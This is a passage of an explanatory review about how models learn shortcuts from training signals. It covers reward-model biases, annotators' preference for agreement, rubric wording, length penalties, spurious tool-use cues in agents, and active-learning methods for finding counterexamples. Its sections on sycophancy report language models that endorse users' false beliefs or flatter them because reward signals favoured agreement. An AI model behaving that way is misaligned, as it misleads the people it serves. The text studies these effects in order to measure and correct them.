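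Miscalibration varied widely between features. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so miscalibration was lowest for structure. Jargon was less strongly associated with people's choices in the counterfactual pairs than in the training data. In the training data, it may have accompanied something else that annotators wanted, such as expert content, in which case the reward models learned to reward the vocabulary instead.

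Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response as the winner. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Change in miscalibration after the new training |
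|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Length | Redundant wording | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user and praise | +3.8 points |
| Structure | List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration got worse for lists and sycophancy because the reward models had not been overusing those features. Before the correction, they chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often. Every new pair marks the response with the added feature as the worse one, which trains a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Anyone using this method should therefore measure human preferences first, which costs more than the rewriting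 alone.

### Whether annotators reward flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. A common explanation is that annotators like responses that agree with them. The main early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices.

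No feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also rewarded truthfulness. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the 23 features captured most of what that model had learned to predict.

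In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic replies. Training Claude 2 with the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy, although Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage.

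The regression has a weakness, because a response that matches the user's beliefs is often simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by first judging whether the user's claim was valid. A language model then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers, from Meta, applied this method to three datasets:

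| Dataset | How people made the choices | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voted on responses, usually from two different models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries chose among four responses | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

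*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture varied values. The paper argues that a model's ordinary responses to a prompt are too alike to reveal what different people want, so the dataset uses responses generated to differ from one another.

The gap also depends on what the user has claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
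|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own work or actions | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also tended to reject responses that wrongly challenged a valid claim. The researchers conclude that much of the preference for agreement is appropriate, and that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally prefer flattery.

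That conclusion holds for the averages, but the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users seem to have rewarded models for agreeing when they shouldn't have. A small gap can still have a large effect on a policy, as the jargon example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these labels. They acknowledge that when data is full of valid claims, raters could have good reasons to reward agreement, and a model could still learn that agreement itself earns reward. Such data would be ambiguous in the same way as the red squares and blue circles, because the correct response would usually also be the one that agrees with the user.

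The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both find a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, and they differ mainly in how much of it they count as sycophancy.

The effect of the collection method is harder to determine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters in Chatbot Arena may pick what they personally like, while annotators in Community Alignment may think more about values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and kinds of claim. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. Language alone does not explain the low figure for Community Alignment, because the gap was only 0.7 points among its English examples. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to give the same response pairs to people working under different protocols.

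The measurements are also noisy. Two other language models graded many of the same responses and found positive gaps in all three datasets, but any two graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the two were tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The paper recommends that developers use more representative annotators and check that agreeable responses are not preferred too often when the user is wrong. Inoculation prompting instead changes the training prompts and leaves the labels unchanged.

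### The wording of a rubric

Developers can also replace annotators with a language model that scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric is then part of the task specification, and its wording can create an unintended shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. They picked these from about 3,600 because a scoring model that prioritised them was likely to favour sycophantic responses.

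Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric, which typically put accuracy and honest criticism first.

The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with the GRPO algorithm. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, a judge scored them, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each copy on 3,328 messages designed to get a model to endorse a doubtful claim.

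| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the opposing rubrics averaged 2.95 points and had the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it might have kept growing with longer training.

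Compared with the neutral rubric, the emphasised rubrics accounted for about two points of the difference and their opposites for about one. This is a small effect, given that the rubrics sometimes explicitly told the judge to penalise disagreement and that the researchers had chosen the values to produce an effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that rubric wording can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy.

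Information in the prompt can have a larger effect than the rubrics did. In the same paper, placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without further training.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A developer who notices that a policy writes too much can subtract a penalty for length from its reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B and an open reward model, using the reward

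R = R_model − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each value. The table compares training without the penalty and with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
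| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so RLHF alone did not cause the change. The penalty did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

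Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one spurious feature moves the policy towards another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the resulting directness as a sign of confidence. This is plausible, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. Shorter responses may also give a small model fewer tokens in which to work out an answer, and the experiment does not separate that effect from optimisation towards a confident tone.

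Developers can miss substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. The policy then learns to write different responses, in which length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues classify the main outcomes by what happens to the policy's own responses after training:

| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
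|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can always tell these four outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different reference policies. After training, each case ends in a different cell of the table. A tester can distinguish the outcomes by measuring quality and the other spurious features on responses from the trained policies.

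An existing correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during training, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of those four, the new bias was stronger than the original one.

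Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect, and the other 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's quality. The paper recommends testing a correction with at least two reference policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in each. This requires extra training runs or at least sampling many responses and keeping the one that scores highest, which takes less compute.

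### Correcting several shortcuts together

If correcting one feature can push a policy towards another, it makes sense to correct several at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM, which changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

L = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂C

K measures how similar the two responses are in their suspected shortcut features, from near 0 when the values are very different to 1 when they are identical. Because K is subtracted, the model needs a larger difference in reward between responses that match on length or tone, so it has to use other differences between them. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch, and it discourages the model from giving rewards that track any of these features.

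The second term probably has the larger effect. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. At that value, if the model cannot yet separate a pair with identical features, the pair gets only about 5% more weight than in ordinary training.

With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 87.0% for the best competing method. It also had the highest average, 71.0% against 70.1% for the next model, on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in style and content. On that benchmark's hardest level, however, it scored 46.9%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 53.0% of one competitor. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

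Those correlations come from a fixed set of responses, so they cannot rule out substitution. Ye and colleagues also trained policies with PRISM. These policies won more comparisons than policies trained with other reward models, and their responses stayed moderately long. This is better evidence, but it does not show whether the policies became overconfident.

The method requires a list of suspected shortcuts and a way to score each one. Simple programs can measure length and variety of vocabulary, but GPT-4o rated sycophancy and other qualities from 0 to 10, which adds a cost for every training response. The features also need to be chosen carefully. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate helpfulness, and penalizing the correlation between reward and helpfulness would work against the reward model's purpose.

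### Agents that learn the wrong reason to use a tool

A reward that depends only on correct answers avoids the biases of preference labels, but it doesn't specify how a model should reach those answers. This matters for agents, which are models that take actions such as searching the web or running code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model web search and Python, and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. Search generally helps with the factual questions and Python with the maths.

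In each experiment, the researchers added one irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, to all the factual questions. They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. The table shows how much the cue increased the search rate, in percentage points, on problems like those in training (DeepMath) and on a separate set of school maths problems (GSM8K).

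| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Instruction to put the final answer between tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Tag reading "reference" | +7.7 | +20.1 |

For agents trained without cues, the increase was never more than 1.8 points. The needless searches often did little visible harm. Adding the web index tag raised the agent's search rate on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered its accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a developer who looked only at final answers would probably not notice the extra searches.

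Adding code-related cues to the maths problems instead did not have the same effect. These cues raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, no more than the variation among agents trained without cues. Yang and colleagues link this to what the agent learned during training. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths, so it had no newly successful use of Python to associate with a cue.

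The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the researchers put the code cues on the factual questions, which the agent learned to answer, searches on maths problems rose by no more than 3.5 points. A cue seems to increase a tool's use substantially only if the agent has learned to use the tool well and the cue is related to it in meaning. But web search was the only tool in the experiments that the agent learned to use well, so something particular to it could also explain the difference.

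The shortcut also weakened as the cue became less reliable. With the answer-tag instruction, searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but each setting had only one training run, so its exact position is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. They used a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether the question required each tool call, and deducted 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. Searches on the maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This method requires judging every tool call during training. The published results with this reward cover only maths problems, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when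 a factual question required it.

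## Letting the model choose which examples are labelled

An example that contradicts a shortcut is useful only if someone finds and labels it. Small random samples often miss such examples, and people can search for them only if they already suspect what the shortcut is. In active learning, the model instead selects which examples people label next.

### The active-learning loop

Tamkin and colleagues, who devised the example of the red squares and blue circles, used a standard version of the method. On Waterbirds it worked as follows:

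1. People label a small seed set, in this case 40 images.
2. The developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on the seed set.
3. The fine-tuned model predicts a label for every image in a large unlabelled pool, and an acquisition function converts each prediction into a score.
4. People label the five images with the highest scores.
5. The developer adds these to the labelled set, fine-tunes the original pretrained model again on all of it, and returns to step 3.

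The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out, which here was after 320 extra images, or 64 rounds.

Developers need a rule for when to stop fine-tuning in each round. They usually watch accuracy on a separate validation set, but someone with 40 labels can't spare many for that. Tamkin and colleagues instead stopped when the training loss had dropped to 0.1% of its starting value. In a smaller trial, models trained with this rule averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.6% using a validation set, and a run took 74 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

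### Three ways to score uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling, the most common kind of active learning, selects the examples on which the model is least sure. Let p₁ be the probability the model gives to its most likely label, p₂ the probability of the next, and so on. There are three standard scores:

- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The highest score wins.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The lowest score wins.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The highest score wins.

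Suppose the pool holds three bird photographs and there are only two possible labels. The model's top probabilities for the photographs are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.55, so the other label has probabilities of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.45.

| Image | Top probability | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 bits |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 bits |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 bits |

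All three scores select image C. With two labels they always rank examples in the same order, but with more labels they can disagree. If a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one image and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 for another, margin selects the first image while least confidence and entropy select the second. On a dataset with 182 labels, Tamkin and colleagues found that margin did slightly better than the other two, perhaps because it measures only the uncertainty that could change the model's prediction.

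### Why a bird on the wrong background looks uncertain

A simple model shows where probabilities like these could come from. Suppose the network adds up evidence that the picture shows a waterbird and converts the total z into a probability with σ(z), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A clearly visible waterbird adds 1.65 to z, a water background adds 1.85, and a land background subtracts 1.85.

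- Image A, a waterbird on water, has a total of 3.50, which gives a probability of 0.97.
- Image B is also a waterbird on water, but reeds hide most of the bird, so it adds only 0.35. The total is 2.20 and the probability 0.90.
- Image C, a waterbird on land, has a total of −0.20. The network calls it a landbird, with a probability of 0.55.

Evidence from the bird and the background adds up when they match and nearly cancels when they don't, so Image C gets the highest uncertainty score. Its label would also be the most useful of the three, because Image C is the only image on which the bird rule and the background rule disagree. Choosing it doesn't require anyone to know in advance that backgrounds are a problem. But the evidence cancels only if the network already gives the bird and the background similar weight.

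### Results on four datasets

Tamkin and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on four datasets. They fine-tuned BiT, a family of networks pretrained on large photograph collections, on the three image datasets and RoBERTa-large on the text dataset. The Treeperson task is to detect whether a photograph contains a person. In training, 90% of the photographs with people also contain a building, and 90% of those without people contain a tree. iWildCam consists of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras in new places. The Amazon task is to predict star ratings from reviews by new reviewers.

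| Dataset | Labels used, including the seed set | Gain over random sampling | Share of labels needed to match random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 360 | 11 points | 20% |
| iWildCam | 1,638 | 9 points | 56% |
| Treeperson | 360 | 2 points | 63% |
| Amazon | 100 | 1 point | 77% |

The saving in labels is much larger on Waterbirds than on the other datasets. The accuracy gain there came from the mismatched birds, on which accuracy rose by an average of 25 points. Half of the evaluation images are mismatched, so that rise alone would add about 12.5 points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by only 11 points, which suggests that accuracy on matched birds fell slightly.

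The examples that the models selected for labelling support this explanation. On both Waterbirds and Treeperson, uncertainty sampling picked a disproportionate number of mismatched images. On Amazon it favoured low ratings and rare product categories, although the model was not given the reviews' categories.

Tamkin and colleagues also built versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 95% of the birds matched their background. As this share rose, accuracy fell steeply with random sampling but much less with uncertainty sampling. Since the images and the method were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that active learning helped by resolving the ambiguity. Treeperson's weaker correlation may partly explain why it gained less, but the difference was small (90% instead of 95%), so something else probably contributed. People in ordinary street scenes may be harder to recognise than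 birds pasted onto a background.

### What pretraining contributes

When Tamkin and colleagues repeated the image experiments with networks that had not been pretrained, active learning did not help and sometimes did harm, whatever training settings they tried. On Waterbirds, such a network picked too many images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. Only about a quarter of the training images have water backgrounds, so the network was selecting for a rare background but not for a mismatch between bird and background.

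The amount of pretraining data may also matter. A version of BiT pretrained on a smaller dataset did not beat random sampling on iWildCam, while two versions pretrained on a larger one did. A deeper network brought no further gain.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal signals can tell them apart. The simple model above assumes this too. To test the idea, they trained linear classifiers on the signals in BiT's second-to-last layer to identify both the bird and the background. There are four combinations, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy was 40.2% with the pretrained network and 31.1% with the untrained one. After fine-tuning on the seed set and 20 more images, accuracy was 42.4% and 34.0%, respectively.

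Landbirds on land, the largest group, dominate those averages. If all four groups count equally, the figures before fine-tuning are about 47% and 28%, a clearer difference. But a classifier that is wrong more than half the time has not separated the classes well, so the paper's description of the classes as "far more linearly separable" seems too strong. Better separation accompanies better selection in these experiments, but they don't show that one causes the other.

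Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not help with every kind of image. In preliminary tests on tumours in tissue samples and on land use in satellite pictures, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling, or did worse.

### When useful labels get lost among the old ones

Finding counterexamples does not guarantee that a model will learn from them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied the case where a developer already has many labels, starting with 4,500 labelled examples and adding 500 more in five rounds of 100. They measured accuracy on minority groups, using a pretrained ResNet-18 for images and BERT for text.

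Two of Chew and Wang's benchmarks gave very different results. In Dominoes, each input joins a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit, and each kind of object usually appears with its own digit. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of identity groups are correlated with toxicity. Besides random and least-confidence selection, they tried CoreSet, which selects examples unlike those already labelled, and BADGE, which selects a varied batch of uncertain examples.

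| Selection method | Minority examples among those selected | Minority accuracy, Dominoes | Minority accuracy, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 25.4% | 40.1% |
| Least confidence | 35.8% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| CoreSet | 54.4% | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| BADGE | 30.0% | 40.5% | 40.3% |

The shares in the second column come from Chew and Wang's discussion of Dominoes. On that dataset, informed selection raised minority accuracy by about 15 points, but CoreSet did almost no better than BADGE despite its much larger share of counterexamples. On CivilComments, informed selection made no real difference.

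Chew and Wang offer two explanations. The first is dilution. If D_o is the old labelled set and D_q the set of newly selected examples, training on both together minimises

L = (|D_q| / (|D_o| + |D_q|)) L_q + (|D_o| / (|D_o| + |D_q|)) L_o

where L_q and L_o are the average losses on each set. With 500 new labels and 4,500 old ones, the new examples have only 10% of the weight. In the Waterbirds experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, the model had selected 320 of the final 360 images, or 89%. That difference alone could explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

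Their other explanation is that a large network may memorise the selected examples as exceptions to its shortcut, as in the work of Sagawa, Bayat and their colleagues.

### Training so that old labels help with new ones

Chew and Wang's remedy, Cumulative Active Meta-Learning (CAML), keeps the selected examples apart from the rest. Meta-learning means adjusting how a model learns, as well as what it has learned so far. After one round of selection, CAML minimises

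L₁(θ) = L_{D₀}(θ) + L_{D₁}(θ − η∇L_{D₀}(θ))

Here θ denotes the model's weights, D₀ is the original labelled set and D₁ is the first selected batch. The expression θ − η∇L_{D₀}(θ) gives the weights after one small training step, of size η, on D₀. The second term is therefore the loss on D₁ after that step.

A first-order approximation makes the effect easier to see:

L₁(θ) ≈ L_{D₀}(θ) + L_{D₁}(θ) − η ∇L_{D₀}(θ) · ∇L_{D₁}(θ)

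The last term lowers the loss when the two gradients point in the same direction, meaning that a change to the model that helps on the original labels also helps on the selected ones. Relying more on the background would reduce the loss on matched birds but increase it on mismatched ones, so the gradients would conflict, while relying more on the bird would reduce it on both.

Later rounds build on earlier ones. After n rounds, the objective is

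Lₙ(θ) = L_{D₀}(θ) + Σᵢ L_{Dᵢ}(θ − η∇Lᵢ₋₁(θ)), with i running from 1 to n

so each new batch tests a step taken on everything that came before it. Chew and Wang argue that this suits active learning because the model selects each batch after training on the previous ones, so the batches are not independent.

The next table shows how many points CAML added to minority accuracy, compared with putting the same number of selected examples into the ordinary training set.

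| Selection method | Dominoes | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.7 | +9.1 |
| Least confidence | +12.7 | +17.7 |
| CoreSet | +27.8 | +24.0 |
| BADGE | +14.4 | +22.4 |

The largest gain was on Waterbirds, where minority accuracy with BADGE rose 29.9 points, from 39.1% to 69.0%. On SpuCo, a benchmark with birds and dogs on different backgrounds, the largest gain was 14.3 points. The gains for CoreSet are especially informative because it had found the most counterexamples on Dominoes but benefited little from them under ordinary training, as one would expect if dilution and memorisation were reducing the effect of those examples.

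Part of CAML's benefit could come simply from giving the selected examples more weight. Each batch of 100 gets a full term in the objective, so five batches count five times as much as the original 4,500 labels. Chew and Wang compared CAML only with ordinary training, and a comparison with ordinary training that gives the selected examples extra weight would show how much the training step itself adds. It probably adds something, because CAML still gained 9.1 points on CivilComments with random batches. These have about the same mixture as the original labels, so giving them more weight would not favour minority examples. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, extra weight on minority groups also failed to make large networks accurate on those groups.

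In further tests on Dominoes, CAML's advantage grew with the share of minority examples in each batch and with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorising harder. The method needs one extra pass through the network for every batch selected so far. A full Waterbirds run took 14 hours on one graphics processor instead of 5, and a CivilComments run took 5 hours instead of 3.5.

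### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling cannot find counterexamples that the model confidently gets wrong. Suppose the network in the simple model above had learned to rely almost entirely on the background, so that a waterbird adds only 0.10 and the background adds or subtracts 3.40. It would label a waterbird on water correctly with a probability of 0.97, and would call a waterbird on land a landbird with a probability of 0.96. Because the model is almost as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one, the loop would pass over the waterbird on land, even though labelling that image would help the model most.

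This can happen when the seed set contains no counterexamples, which is true of about 13% of random draws of 40 Waterbirds images. Uncertainty sampling is less likely to reveal a shortcut the stronger that shortcut is.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024), in *ALVIN*, designed a method for language tasks that looks for these confident mistakes. Their example is an entailment whose hypothesis contains a negation, which a model that has learned the negation shortcut will confidently call a contradiction. In each round, ALVIN does the following:

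1. It sorts the labelled examples by how the model handled them in training. An example counts as minority if the model always got it wrong, or got it right and later wrong again. The rest count as majority.
2. It pairs minority examples with random majority examples that have the same label.
3. For each pair it creates 15 artificial points, called anchors, between the two examples in the network's internal representation. If f(x) is the representation of x, an anchor is a = λf(x_min) + (1 − λ)f(x_maj), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.
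4. It finds the unlabelled examples closest to the anchors, and people label the most uncertain of these.

The anchors keep the search near examples that share a label but differ in their other features. The search still selects candidates by uncertainty, but only within that region.

Korakakis and colleagues tested the method with BERT on six datasets for sentiment, NLI and paraphrase detection. They started with labels for 0.1% of each pool and added more until they reached 10%. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test data and on data from a different source.

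| Share of pool labelled | Test data | Random | Uncertainty | ALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary | 64.2% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| 1% | Different source | 54.4% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| 10% | Ordinary | 76.5% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| 10% | Different source | 64.7% | 64.9% | 69.4% |

With 10% of the pool labelled, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on in-distribution test data but only matched it on out-of-distribution data, so testing only in-distribution would have made it look modestly successful. With 1% labelled, it was slightly worse than random sampling on both. ALVIN's lead was also small at 1%, so ALVIN helps less when labels are scarcest.

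The examples that ALVIN chose were easy for a well-trained model. Korakakis and colleagues measured this with a model trained on each full dataset. Its average entropy was 0.239 on the examples chosen by uncertainty sampling, 0.123 on those chosen by ALVIN and 0.121 on random ones.

They also tested how easily a classifier could detect a negation from the trained NLI models' internal representations. Its accuracy was 87.2% after random sampling, 93.7% after uncertainty sampling and 82.6% after ALVIN. Uncertainty sampling apparently made the shortcut feature more available, although a model need not use every feature it represents. For word overlap, uncertainty sampling made almost no difference and ALVIN lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 5 points.

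ALVIN depends on how well its first step sorts examples into minority and majority groups. On the two NLI datasets where the true groups were known, it found 94% to 96% of the minority examples. Korakakis and colleagues do not report what share of the examples it put in the minority belonged there, and a rule that put every example in the minority would find 100%. The method also cannot start from a minority example if the seed set has none. Choosing 100 examples took 781 seconds on one sentiment dataset, compared with 173 for plain uncertainty sampling, but this is little time compared with the labelling.

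### Outliers and wrong labels

High uncertainty can also mean that an example is too hard for the model or that its question has no single answer. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), eight active-learning methods did no better than random selection at choosing training examples for models that answer questions about images. This held across four datasets and five models, including one pretrained on images with text. Starting with more labelled examples narrowed the gap, but the methods still did not beat random selection, even when half the pool was labelled at the start.

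Karamcheti and colleagues traced the problem to what they call collective outliers, groups of similar examples that a model cannot learn. They trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout. The researchers looked at 100 of these examples from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable type. Some required the model to read words in the picture or use outside knowledge. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

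All the methods kept selecting these questions because the model stayed unsure about them no matter how many it had seen. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning matched the accuracy of random selection with a third to a half as many labels. The advantage shrank when they removed less of the pool. This shows that the outliers caused much of the failure, but removing them isn't a practical remedy, since the researchers needed labels for the whole pool to identify them.

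In Waterbirds, by contrast, a label can resolve the model's uncertainty about a mismatched image. Real pools contain both kinds of uncertain example, and none of the three scores distinguishes between them. For example, a photograph too blurred to show either bird or background would also get a probability near 0.5.

Wrong labels do more damage in active learning than in random sampling. The model often selects difficult examples, on which people make more mistakes, and each example makes up a larger share of a small dataset. If a hurried annotator labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the example supports the background rule instead of contradicting it. Tamkin and colleagues note that the method needs fairly accurate labels, which may mean paying for trained annotators.

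### Whether the selected labels suit another model

Active learning was unreliable before pretrained models became common. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested it on four text-classification datasets with three older kinds of model. Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of the comparisons. For most combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one selection method did better than random, but the best method varied. Someone starting a new project has to pick a method in advance and can check that choice only by also labelling a random sample, which uses up the labels active learning was supposed to save.

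Labelled data also often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. When Lowell and colleagues trained a different kind of model on the selected data, it outperformed one trained on randomly sampled data in only 37.5% of cases. Examples on which one model's predictions are uncertain may not be the most useful for training another. Results were better for recognising names of people and places in text, where the selected data usually helped both the original model and its successor.

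The models in these experiments lacked the kind of pretraining that Tamkin and colleagues found essential, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Reuse could still be a problem, because pretrained models rely on different features. A model that relies on backgrounds would need different counterexamples from one that relies on the size of the bird.

### Selecting examples for a prompt

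In-context learning involves two separate choices, namely which examples people label and which of those go into the prompt for a particular question. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, studied both. Their method, vote-k, looks for examples that are typical of the pool but differ from one another. It links each unlabelled example v to the 150 others with the most similar meaning. A candidate u then receives a vote from every unlabelled example linked to it:

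score(u) = Σ 10^(−c(v)), summed over the unlabelled examples v that are linked to u

Here c(v) is the number of v's 150 neighbours that vote-k has already selected. An example with no selected neighbours contributes a full vote, while one with a single selected neighbour contributes a tenth of a vote. Vote-k therefore favours parts of the pool that it has not yet covered. After selecting a tenth of the budget this way, it has the language model answer the remaining examples. It then fills the rest of the budget with examples from across the range of the model's confidence, leaving out the most confident tenth.

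Across ten datasets, vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points with 100 labels and 5.8 points with 18. With 100 labels, a search program chose the most similar labelled examples for each test question, and with 18 they all fitted into the prompt. Su and colleagues also compared other selection methods on three of the tasks:

| Selection method, 100 labels | Completing a description | Sentiment, five levels | Tracking a dialogue |
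|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| Least confidence | 68.4% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Diversity only | 68.2% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| Vote-k without confidence scores | 69.5% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| Vote-k | 70.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |

Least confidence helped on every task but always did worse than vote-k. The version of vote-k that ignores confidence did nearly as well as the full method and ran more than ten times as fast, so choosing examples that cover the pool seems to matter more here than the model's confidence.

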